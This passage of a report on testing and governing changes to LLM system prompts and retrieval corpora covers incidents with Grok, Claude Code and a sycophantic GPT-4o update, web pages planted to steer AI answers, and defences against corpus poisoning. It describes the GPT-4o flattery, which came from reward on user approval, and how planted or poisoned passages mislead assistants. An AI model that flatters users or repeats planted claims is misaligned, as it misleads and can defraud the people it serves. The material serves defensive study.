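- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
- It will continue the ablations to learn what each line does.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

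Anthropic will also have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. Much of this plan resembles what banks do with models, particularly the sensitivity analysis and the retesting after each change, but it doesn't include approval by anyone independent of the product team. Every edit will go through the broad tests, but only edits that seem risky will go through the slower steps. The length limit would presumably have counted as risky, but that depends on someone recognising the risk.

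### A fault in the weights, with a prompt as first aid

Heavier checks on model weights don't guarantee a better result. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. Several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

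The update had passed more kinds of checks than OpenAI or anyone else describes for a prompt edit in these cases. OpenAI had run automated evaluations and safety tests, and a small number of users had tried the new version and liked it. Some experts who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update because the other results were good. Banks would call this a failure of effective challenge, because competent reviewers raised a concern but lacked the influence to delay the launch.

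OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about another 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy and decided that behavioural problems could block a launch even when the measured results looked good. It also planned to rely more on its experts' impressions.

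OpenAI published no measurements of how well the emergency prompt worked. Still, the episode is a good argument against requiring full validation before every prompt edit. If the company had needed even two days to approve the edit, customers would have had the old weights back before the new prompt took effect. An emergency exception, with a full review afterwards, would have allowed the quick edit.

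### Web pages planted to steer answers

The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes a telephone fraud that is the best-documented case of planted pages on the open web with a victim. Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, searched Google for the cruise line Royal Caribbean's customer service number. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, highlighted an impostor's number. The person who answered knew the prices and pick-up points of the cruise line's shuttles in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. He noticed suspicious charges the next day and got them reversed.

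The reporter found the same number in answers from both Google and ChatGPT, which also gave it as the helpline for other cruise lines. Fraudsters typically post such numbers on review sites and message boards until search systems treat them as common knowledge. Nobody established how long this number had been there. Google said it had "taken action" on several examples, while OpenAI said many of the pages seemed to have gone but ChatGPT's information could take time to update. Two specialists suggested a stronger remedy, taking business phone numbers only from databases that Google has already checked. A bank could likewise take fee information only from a checked database.

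BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how little effort it takes to manipulate AI answers. He published a made-up article on his own website about his success as a competitive hot dog eater. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating it by the next day. Claude wasn't fooled, according to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes* (2026). Some chatbots noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. In May 2026, Google added an explicit mention of attempts to manipulate AI answers to its spam policy, but says this only clarified a rule it already enforced.

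Germain chose a subject on which no other page could contradict him. ProPublica found a similar gap by accident while investigating a Texas businessman. The website of a company he had registered claimed more than 850 employees and oil storage on several continents. Somebody had made the site with a $2.99-a-month AI website builder, and everything on it appeared to be fictional, but Google's AI Overviews presented its claims as fact. Google replied that there might be no good information for such uncommon searches. The hosting company took the site down after ProPublica's inquiry, but nobody knows who made it or whether they meant to influence AI systems.

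The evidence on political propaganda is more disputed. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, and researchers suspected in early 2025 that its real audience was chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, found much less repetition. It put 13 questions to four chatbots several times from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network, mostly with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

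The audit also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as false. All 34 answers that cited the network were responses to narrow questions closely matching NewsGuard's or Pravda's own stories, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited it. The researchers conclude that the citations usually result from a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little, and that deliberate manipulation is a less likely explanation.

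Both explanations lead to much the same precaution for the assistant's operator, which is to have good sources on each question. A data void on the open web resembles the sparse corpora in which Zhang and colleagues' attacks worked best. The audit was small, and its authors call it preliminary.

Planted pages can also influence a model's weights through its training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models.

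### Cases that never become public

Public cases are a skewed sample of what goes wrong. Grok appears so often partly because it replies in public. If a bank's assistant misquoted a fee in private chats, few outsiders would know, and journalists would be less interested in it than in a chatbot that praises Hitler. The number of bad answers in each case is also unknown. As thezvi concedes, people had unlimited attempts to provoke Grok and selected its worst posts, and some of their messages may have contained hidden instructions.

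Most of the technical detail comes from the operators, who have reputations to protect. In July 2025, xAI blamed leftover code rather than the model, which suited the company. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted to errors of judgement, which makes their accounts somewhat more believable, but outsiders can't check those either.

Nobody publishes a count of the changes that did no harm. Suppose that five prompt edits caused public trouble over some period. If operators made 500 edits in that time, 1% went wrong, and if they made 50,000, only 0.01% did. The same figure is missing for changes to weights, so the cases can't show which kind of change fails more often. They are more useful as a list of ways in which particular checks have failed:

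| Case | What changed | Checks beforehand | Who noticed | How long it lasted | What the operator did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | One employee added a line to the prompt | None that stopped the edit | Users | Not disclosed | Removed the line |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised prompt edit | A review, which the editor bypassed | Users and journalists | Several hours | Published its prompts; promised stricter review and constant monitoring |
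| Grok, July 2025 | A code update added discarded instructions | Tests of the model with its prompt and tools | Users and xAI staff | 16 hours | Deleted the instructions; replayed the bad threads; added monitoring |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | The web filled with jokes about the last incident | Not disclosed | xAI and outside critics | Six days at most | Added prompt lines on searches and opinions |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | A length limit in the prompt | Several weeks of internal tests | Anthropic, while investigating users' complaints | Four days | Broad tests of every prompt change; ablations; gradual release of risky changes |
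| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New weights | Automated tests, expert testers and a trial with users | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | About five days | Emergency prompt edit, then old weights; new tests for sycophancy |
| Cruise helpline, 2025 | Web pages with a false telephone number | Google's ordinary search ranking | A defrauded customer | Unknown | Google acted on several examples |
| Hot-dog article, 2026 | One invented web page | Ordinary search ranking | The reporter who planted it | Unknown | Google's spam policy now mentions AI answers |

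## Studies of how prompts and document collections are maintained

Operators rarely publish how often they edit prompts, but researchers have counted edits in software that outsiders can inspect. The instructions of popular coding agents change once or twice a week on average, and developers often leave no record of why they changed a line or whether they tested it. Most of this evidence comes from open-source projects, so the findings may not apply to organisations with stricter private procedures.

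### How often prompts change

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied five coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran 1,911 releases, each in a clean environment with the same user message, and redirected the agent's first request to their own server, which recorded what the model would have received. This worked for 1,886 releases. The instructions or tool descriptions differed in 544 (29%) of the 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases they could compare. That comes to one or two changes a week per agent over the period studied, close to the pace at the invented bank.

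The median change affected only 0.6% to 2% of the text, depending on the agent, and 5 to 10 releases accounted for half of each agent's edits. An independent reviewer could read those large revisions without delaying the rest. But Cartagena and Teixeira changed agents' conduct considerably with three sentences, so reviewing only large revisions would miss some risky edits.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* measures changes in the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Between releases, Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words in the Sonnet series and 1,424 in the Opus series. Sonnet prompts grew by an average of 362 words per release, so the average Sonnet release added about 840 words and removed about 480. These revisions are substantial given that five recent prompts average 3,080 words, although a reworded sentence counts as both removed and added.

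In one series of leaked Claude prompts, an average of 15,049 words changed from one version to the next, more than ten times as many as in the published series. Leaked versions are poor evidence of what a vendor changed, because collectors usually get them by prompting a model to reveal its instructions, and nobody outside the vendor can confirm that the text is complete, accurate or correctly dated. If one leak includes the instructions for tools and the next leaves them out, thousands of words seem to disappear even though the vendor may have changed nothing. Some of the difference between the leaked and published series may still be real, since the published prompts leave out most of the text about tools and that text may change more often.

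Even an accurate copy can mislead if it comes from an unusual version. Paixão and colleagues found that version 2.1.69 of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with one search tool, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next version restored the definitions a day later. Someone who had copied only version 2.1.69 would have concluded that Anthropic had discarded most of its instructions.

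### What developers change and what they write down

Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, examined 1,262 edited prompts from 243 open-source projects, up to August 2024. Many edits did several things at once, so the researchers identified 1,463 separate changes:

| Kind of change | Share |
|---|---|
| Adding instructions, examples or other content | 30.1% |
| Changing the meaning of existing content | 25.5% |
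| Rewording without changing the meaning | 17.4% |
| Removing content | 8.8% |
| Formatting | 7.9% |
| Correcting spelling or grammar | 4.9% |
| Other | 5.4% |

Nearly two-thirds of the changes altered the prompt's content, while about 30% affected only wording, format or spelling. If the bank's edits are similar, a colleague could approve almost a third of them and leave the rest for closer review. But staff would have to sort the edits correctly. When two of the researchers independently labelled 65 edits, their labels overlapped by only 65% on average, even though they had written the definitions together. Their categories were finer than "trivial" and "consequential", so the bank's staff might agree more often, though some cases would still be borderline.

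Some edits made a prompt contradict itself. In one project, a developer reduced the chunk size in a code-writing instruction from 400 lines to 150 but left a request for the next 400 lines at the end of the prompt. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to flag 205 possible contradictions and confirmed 15 by hand, about 1% of the edited prompts. The true number may be higher, because they checked only what the model had flagged. A careful colleague could catch most of these errors by reading the whole prompt instead of only the changed line.

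Developers seldom explained their prompt edits in commit messages, the short notes that usually accompany saved changes. They mentioned the prompt change in only 204 of 931 messages (21.9%), and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". That left 62, about 7% of all the messages, with any useful detail. A team could restore the old wording from the version history, but a later editor would have trouble knowing whether a strange sentence was an accident or a fix for a serious fault.

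Changes to the newer agents' instructions are better documented. For the four open-source agents, Paixão and colleagues traced these changes to 496 pieces of development work. Developers explained the instruction change itself in 48% of cases, explained only the accompanying code change in 42%, and gave no reason in 10%. The improvement on 21.9% is partly due to a wider search, which included review discussions and linked problem reports as well as commit messages.

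Developers seem to explain changes more often when the changes go through review. They gave no reason for 38% of the changes they committed directly, but for only 7% of those they submitted as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can discuss before accepting them. This doesn't prove that review led to the explanations, since developers may commit minor changes directly. Developers cited safety for only two of the 24 explained changes to rules on permissions and hard-to-reverse actions, while 13 were meant to correct or steer the model's behaviour. If the bank sent edits for independent review only when developers mentioned safety, it would miss most changes of this kind.

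### How developers test prompts

Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to check whether prompt edits worked. They started with 101 projects whose developers had documented a prompt change, but found test cases or sample inputs they could run in only seven. The model's answers changed as intended in four, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The other 94 projects may also have had tests that the researchers couldn't run, because many prompts depended on databases or user input they couldn't reproduce.

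More recent studies of agents show that developers test ordinary code more than the parts that depend on a model. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. Safeguards were common. For example, 142 of the 152 projects that gave agents several routes to the same kind of action had some form of approval or authorisation. Tests with hostile input, or of failures spread over several tool calls, were rare. The researchers recorded whether a safeguard existed, which doesn't establish that it works. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that existing tests left more than half of the code unexecuted on average and were poor at detecting bugs deliberately inserted into model-dependent code.

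Interviews can reveal some of the private company practices that public code doesn't show. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) draws on interviews with five practitioners. Many preferred editing prompts to further training, because models were already capable enough and the harder task was to express company policies and unusual cases. One had spent two months only adjusting prompts. The practitioners considered testing a high priority, but often assembled their test questions informally. When a prompt contains company policies, poorly chosen test questions can leave a policy untested.

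Practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) often relied on "vibe checks", trying the product and judging whether the answers seemed right. Only three could explain reasonably clearly how they did this. Thirteen had tried automated tests of whole systems, but practitioners said these were often "bordering on useless". The tests included scores based on matching words, which can miss errors such as a wrong fee. An informal check by someone who knows the fees may be more useful, but a second reviewer can't repeat it unless someone writes down what to look for.

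*Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* reports a May 2025 survey of 74 software professionals. Only three followed organisation-wide standards for prompts, 34 followed no guidelines, and 68% stopped refining a prompt when the output was "good enough". The survey covered prompts people write for help with programming, where the author sees the answer and can try again, so it is weaker evidence about system prompts, which affect customers the author never meets.

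### Copies that drift apart

Another problem with document collections is that several files may cover the same subject. Instruction files, which developers write for coding agents and store alongside the code, are a small-scale example. Different agents read different files, so a project may need several. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) collected 3,387 such files from 1,000 projects. Among the more popular projects that had any, 42.2% kept more than one format.

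The researchers compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject within a project and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, a location-history app, one file contained an instruction for agents to check the code's formatting with Prettier, while another required Biome. In the study's maintenance analysis, 40.4% of the files had only one recorded modification, so in some projects developers may have updated one file and forgotten the other, though some differences may be deliberate.

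Unclear ownership makes such differences harder to fix. Li, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, examined 24,800 shared prompts and found that 10.1% were exact duplicates. Only five of the 67 general prompt collections credited any authors. The collections were mostly public and included many marketing prompts. A bank can require an owner for each document more easily than a group of volunteers can.

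These studies cover prompts and instruction files, so applying them to a retrieval corpus is an inference. If the bank's pages on the same fee diverged as often as the instruction files, about one pair in six would disagree. In the poisoning experiments, extra correct passages protected the system against a false one, which is a reason to state a fee on several pages. That protection depends on the bank updating every copy, because after a fee change the old copies become false passages that agree with one another. Filling in the fee on every page from a single database would keep the copies consistent, but an error in the database would then appear on every page.

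### The published prompt and the full text

*Configuration, Not Conscience* merges four public prompt collections, gathered in June and July 2026, into a set of 407 files, about 370 of them distinct. Software divided each prompt into paragraphs and used keywords to assign each paragraph a single subject. Tools and protocols accounted for 58.0% of the words, format and style for 12.4%, and safety policy for 5.4%. The order of these subjects is more reliable than their exact shares. In an automated check of 48 paragraphs, the software had assigned the right subject to 35, including only four of the six it had labelled as tools and four of the six it had labelled as safety.

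Only 31 of the 407 files came from a vendor, all of them from Anthropic. For five models, the researchers could compare Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked one:

| Average over five models | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about tools and protocols | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

Safety takes up a much larger share of the published prompts than of the leaked ones, but the percentages imply roughly 1,060 words on safety in the published version and 1,800 in the leaked one. The share is smaller in the leaked prompts because they contain much more text about tools, so it doesn't suggest that Anthropic left out safety rules in practice. For four of the models, between 76% and 94% of the published text's five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked version. For Sonnet 4.6, only 38% did. The high overlap is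 a good sign that the leaks captured the published part accurately, but it can't confirm the other 17,000 words.

If the leaked prompts are close to complete, the published text contains about 15% of the instructions. An outsider who reads only that text could check the stated safety rules but would miss most of the instructions on when to search, open a file or take some other action. Grok's published prompt also left out instructions, including those xAI blamed for the July 2025 failure.

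Paixão and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they recorded the requests directly. In the latest version of Claude Code they captured, the system prompt made up 13% of the request and tool definitions 77%. One tool's description was longer than all the ordinary instructions combined, and it included a rule that the model could use the tool only if the user had explicitly asked for several agents to work together. The researchers captured only the first request in an empty folder, so a real session would contain more text.

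### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues asked 109 people what they wanted to know about system prompts. The researchers first sorted 1,309 prompts into seven subjects, such as safety and communication style, and showed participants real examples. 68% definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when receiving legal, medical or financial advice. The most popular choice was the full prompt (27%), followed by a summary (23%). Many also accepted arguments against transparency, and 73% agreed that disclosure could create security risks.

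Participants could choose several occasions for disclosure. About 60% chose the first time they used a system, and 55% chose each time it was updated. Most (79%) wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions.

The sample was small, 44% of the participants used AI at least daily, and they answered after reading an introduction to system prompts. They were also only stating preferences, and people who ask for a full prompt may not read 20,000 words of it. At about 50 prompt edits a year, the bank would have to send notices almost every week, so a dated list of changes might suit customers better.

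Such a list can show important changes. Neumann and colleagues could see from Anthropic's published prompts that the company had at first allowed Claude some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, then within months ruled out graphic sexual or violent content. The bank's customers would not learn from a list of prompt changes that somebody had replaced a fee page, so the bank would also need to list important document changes.

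## What testing before release can detect

A test with about a thousand questions will usually detect a drop of three percentage points in an assistant's accuracy, but will usually miss a failure that affects one question in ten thousand. Testing is therefore worthwhile for almost every change to a prompt or corpus, but a pass is weak evidence that there are no rare errors, however serious.

### Recording each version

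In an ordinary week at the invented bank, the digital team edits the prompt, staff replace documents and the vendor may update the model. A test result is hard to interpret later unless the bank knows which versions produced it. The bank should record the following together, under one version number:

- the exact model version, because a vendor can point a general name such as "latest" at a new model
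- the full text that the model receives before the customer's question
- a snapshot of the corpus
- the embedding model, passage length, number of passages and re-ranker
- other settings, such as reasoning effort, and the list of tools
- the test questions, the judge model and the judge's instructions

Storage is no obstacle. The bank's 40,000 documents contain roughly 320 megabytes of text, and 800,000 vectors of 384 numbers each take up about 1.2 gigabytes.

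If the prompt and the model change together, as in the Claude Code case, the bank can't tell from one test of the new combination which change caused a drop in performance. It would need results for all four combinations of the old and new prompts and models.

### Running both versions on the same questions

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen regression suite, a small set of test cases that covers the most important tasks and past failures. Software runs the suite whenever somebody changes the model, the prompt template or how the system ranks passages, or makes a major update to the documents. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and increased bias, but don't require the new answers to match the old ones word for word. Staff then accept the new version or go back to the old one.

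The people who edit the prompt will gradually learn which questions are in a fixed test suite, so the bank should keep a second set that they never see and replace some of its questions every few months.

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) recommends scoring answers with a judge model or a measure of similarity in meaning, because requiring an exact match with an expected text would reject many acceptable answers. A short program that compares a quoted fee with the fee schedule is more reliable than either method for checking fees. A judge model is more useful for deciding whether an answer amounts to investment advice.

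The same paper recommends covering different tasks, styles of language and levels of complexity. If the bank chose 17 subjects, four styles and three levels, it would have 204 combinations. Five questions for each would make a suite of 1,020.

Staff should also look at results by subject. *CASPER* (2026) argues for tracking "slices", which are groups of related test cases on which the model does uniformly well or badly. A single failed question may be due to chance, and an overall average can hide poor results in one subject. If the assistant started getting every disputed-payment question wrong, its overall score would fall by at most six points.

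### How many questions a test needs

The bank could give both versions the same questions (a paired test) or give each version its own questions (an unpaired test). The paired test needs far fewer questions, because a question that both versions get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose that 15% of questions change outcome after an edit. The new version gets 9% wrong that the old one got right, and gets 6% right that the old one got wrong, so accuracy falls by three points. The number of questions needed to detect this is about

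$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2(\psi-d^2)}{d^2}$$

where $\psi$ is the share that changes outcome (0.15) and $d$ is the fall in accuracy (0.03). Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.645 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. Setting $z_\beta$ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, known as the test's power. The formula gives about 1,020 questions.

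Around 153 of those questions would change outcome, 92 for the worse and 61 for the better. If the edit did no harm, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this bad would occur less than 1% of the time. This comparison of the two counts is called McNemar's test.

For an unpaired test, the formula is

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

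where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracy of the old and new versions. A fall from 70% to 67% takes about 2,960 questions for each version. Halving the fall that a test can detect roughly quadruples the number of questions:

| Fall in accuracy | Paired test, 15% of outcomes change | Unpaired test, from 70% (questions per version) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 365 | 1,080 |
| 3 points | 1,020 | 2,960 |
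| 1 point | 9,270 | 26,200 |

The 15% is an assumption. Hua and colleagues' human ratings imply that switching templates changes at most about 9% of outcomes. At 9%, the bank would need only 610 questions to detect a three-point fall. The formulas also assume that questions are independent. Five rewordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than five separate questions.

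Some answers change from right to wrong even when nobody has altered the system, so *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) criticises earlier researchers for counting all such changes as a sign of damage. The paper applies a one-sided McNemar test to models that developers have made cheaper to run by storing some numbers less precisely. In one case, the test detected a 0.79% fall in accuracy, a result that would arise by chance about once in 59,000 tests. With 15% of outcomes changing, the bank would need about 14,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small.

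A statistically detectable fall in score may still be no larger than the effect of a harmless rewording. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, an article in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, proposes three measures for validators: variation across prompts, stability, and agreement with human judgement. The article extends the 2011 US guidance to generative AI and describes validating a language model that reduces the number of alerts in sanctions screening. The bank could measure variation across prompts by testing five rewordings of its prompt with the same meaning. If their scores differed by up to two points, a one-point fall after a real edit would be little cause for concern.

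### False alarms and missed falls

Suppose the bank tests 20 behaviours separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, a harmless edit will fail at least one of them with probability

$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64$$

At 50 edits a year, the bank would have about 32 false alarms even if every edit were harmless, and staff would soon start to ignore them.

The bank could lower the risk of a false alarm on each test to 0.25%, but each test would then need about 2,200 questions instead of 1,020. Repeating any failed test with fresh questions would take fewer questions. A harmless edit fails the same test twice only 0.25% of the time, so the risk of a false alarm somewhere among the 20 tests drops to about 5%. But the chance of confirming a real three-point fall also drops, from 80% to 64%.

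A pass shows only that the measured behaviours did not get detectably worse. With 1,020 questions, the test would detect a one-point fall in accuracy only about a fifth of the time and a half-point fall about a tenth of the time. Ten edits that each lower accuracy by half a point could all pass, and together they would lower it by five points. The bank should therefore also compare each new version with one from several months earlier.

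A fall within a single subject is even harder to detect, because each of the 17 subjects has only 60 questions, enough to detect a fall of about 12 points. For the rule against investment advice, having a person read every suspected breach makes more sense than waiting for the average to change.

An assistant that passes every test may still fail occasionally. If it breaks the rule in none of 300 independent test questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, if 200 customers a day ask about investments, it would break the rule about twice a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that affects one question in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 randomly chosen questions. Adding questions won't reveal a fault that nobody scores, such as the sycophancy for which OpenAI had no test.

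### Removing lines and testing combinations

Regression tests can show that a new prompt is worse without showing which line is responsible. Staff can find the line by running an ablation, which means removing one line at a time and repeating the suite. If the bank's two-page prompt has 40 lines, this takes 40,800 answers, or about £400 at an assumed cost of 1p each. The 40 comparisons also carry an 87% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level, so staff should repeat the test behind any surprising result.

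Removing single lines can make two important lines look useless. Suppose one line forbids investment advice and another tells the assistant to pass questions about investments to a human. With both lines, the assistant handles 98% of such questions correctly. Without either one of them, it handles 97%, because the other still works. Without both, it handles 70%. If $S$ is the score with the full prompt, the interaction between lines $a$ and $b$ is

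$$I_{ab}=S-S_{-a}-S_{-b}+S_{-a,-b}$$

where a minus sign marks a removed line. Here it is $98-97-97+70=-26$ points. A team that deleted both lines after seeing the single-line results would lose 28 points.

Forty lines form 780 pairs, which would cost about £8,000 to test. They also form more than a trillion larger combinations, which is too many to test. The digital team could start with pairs that concern the same subject and test each new line against the rules it is most likely to weaken. Full ablations make most sense when the vendor supplies a new model, since the same line can affect two models differently.

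### Releasing to a few customers first

The next step is to give the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of customers. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and 5% of them, or 500, use the new prompt. Each conversation uses only one version, so the unpaired formula applies. If the old version hands 10% of conversations to a human, detecting a rise to 13% takes about 1,400 conversations with each version. This would take three days, and about 1,400 conversations would use the faulty prompt, compared with 30,000 if all customers had received it.

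Rare problems take much longer to detect. If one conversation in 1,000 normally leads to a complaint, detecting a doubling takes about 18,500 conversations per version, or 37 days at this volume. The digital team would have edited its prompt five more times by then. A staged release is therefore good at finding common problems and limits the damage from others, but it can't reliably catch rare ones when the prompt changes every week.

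Staff also need to be able to restore the whole previous version with one command, and should practise doing so. Restoring an old prompt while keeping a new search model would create a combination that nobody has tested. Restoring an old corpus snapshot can bring back last month's fees or a page the bank withdrew for legal reasons, so the bank should keep a list of documents that must not be put back into use.

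### Checking documents as they enter the corpus

Most documents affect only a few answers, so running the whole suite after every replacement would be wasteful. The bank can instead check each document on arrival, using software to confirm that it comes from an approved source, has an owner and a date, and names the page it replaces. For the insurer's booklets, the software can also compare the new file with the previous version and hold it back until somebody has read any changes to amounts, dates or telephone numbers.

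A reviewer has to check the facts in a document, because a planted one can look ordinary. Qian asked ten people with experience in language research to rate 600 documents for suspiciousness. They flagged 14.7% of the documents from the SilentRetrieval attack and 7.3% of the genuine ones. If one of a thousand new documents were planted, reviewers with the same flagging rates would flag about 73 genuine documents and have a 15% chance of flagging the planted one.

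Automated style checks can also miss poisoned documents. One such check rejects documents with high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, reported an average perplexity of 143 for unpoisoned documents. On general questions, poisoned documents scored 119 when the target question was pasted in and 74 when a trained model had rewritten them to match the question. A perplexity filter would therefore reject genuine documents first.

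### Re-testing only the affected answers

Staff should compare the passages that the search returns for a fixed list of questions before and after an update. If the passages, their order, the prompt, the model and the settings are all unchanged, every possible answer is as likely as it was before, so there is no need to re-test.

Software can even predict which questions a new passage will affect. Suppose the search returns eight passages, and $s_8(q)$ is the similarity between question $q$ and the last of them. A new passage $d$ can reach the model only if

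$$\cos(q,d) > s_8(q)$$

Deleting a passage affects a question only if that passage was among the eight retrieved for it. The bank could run this check on 100,000 questions from its logs as well as its 1,020 test questions. For a booklet of 20 passages, that would take about two million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The prediction is exact only if the search is exact, so a bank with an approximate search should run that search on both the old and new snapshots.

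Staff then read the answers to the affected questions. Something is wrong if an answer has changed but the fee is the same. If the fee has changed and the system still gives the old answer, the old page is probably still in the corpus.

For the bank assistant, the procedure could look like this:

| Change | Tests before release | How to release it |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the prompt | The full suite, paired with the old version; pairs of related lines | To 5% of customers for three days |
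| A new model | The full suite, the hidden questions and a complete ablation | To 5% of customers, for longer |
| A fee page | Source and amounts; affected questions | To everyone at once, since the old fee is wrong |
| The insurer's new booklet | Source; changes to amounts and dates; affected questions | The next morning instead of overnight |
| A new embedding model or passage length | The full suite, since any passage may now rank differently | To 5% of customers |

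Running the old and new prompts on 1,020 questions for each of 50 edits a year would cost about £1,000 at 1p per answer. Staff time is the larger expense. If an edit changes 153 outcomes and each takes two minutes to read, one person needs about five hours to review them.

### Open web search

None of this works for an assistant that can search the whole web. The bank can't take a snapshot of an unbounded collection, and a page may change an hour after somebody approves it. Search engines also change their rankings, and a website can show a reviewer one page and the bank's software another.

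The bank could limit the search to a short list of sites, though the sites' content would still change. It could keep a copy of every page used in an answer. It could also put false pages into a private copy of the system and check how the assistant handles them, which is the most that testing can do when the real pages are unknown.

### Filters for planted passages

Pathmanathan and colleagues built two defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, that try to stop an already planted document from ranking highly in searches. RAGPart cuts each document into five fragments and computes a vector for each. It averages the vectors in every possible group of three, which reduces the influence of words planted in one fragment. It then runs a separate search with each of the ten groups and keeps the documents that come up most often. RAGMask hides short stretches of each retrieved document and recalculates the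 document's similarity to the question. If hiding a stretch makes the similarity drop sharply, RAGMask removes that stretch and ranks the documents again.

When attackers pasted the question into irrelevant documents, one common search model returned a planted document for 78% of the questions. RAGPart cut this to 3% and RAGMask to 4%. But the search also found at least one relevant document for fewer questions, down from 78% to 54% with RAGPart and 69% with RAGMask. Pathmanathan and colleagues call the loss minimal, which is hard to accept for RAGPart. RAGMask can do better with gentler settings. In one test on financial questions, it cut a stronger attack's success rate from 95% to 9%, while the search's own success rate fell only from 74% to 71%.

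Neither method can stop a false document that is naturally relevant. The researchers' example is a page stating that the capital of France is Berlin, which any search for the capital of France should find. The same is true of a page with the wrong withdrawal fee, whether somebody planted it or forgot to delete it.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) puts three filters between the search and the model. The first groups the retrieved documents with a different embedding model and keeps the largest group. The second discards documents that open with almost the same words as the question. The third uses a language model to check whether each document contradicts what the model learned in training. The first two filters cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67%, 87% and 64% on three sets of questions to 3%, 14% and 4%, and added a delay of about 12 milliseconds.

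The second filter produced most of that gain, reducing the 67% to 4% on its own. It would work badly for the bank, because legitimate help pages often have a customer's question as their heading. An attacker can also evade it by rewording the question. Such attacks still succeeded 32% of the time on general questions after the first two filters. The third filter cut this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. It also depends on the model knowing the right answer. When Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training, the filter abstained on all ten, and it would probably do the same for questions about the bank's fees.

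### Tracing a poisoned answer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for words that push the model towards a particular answer. Their method, TRACE, measures the influence of a token's vector $x_i$ as

$$\left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\log P_\theta(y\mid x_{1:n})\right\rVert_2$$

TRACE measures a token's influence by how strongly a tiny change in its vector would change the probability that the model writes the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". It collects influential words that recur in several retrieved documents, then repeats the measurement with each of those words in place of the phrase. If influential words still recur, it raises an alarm.

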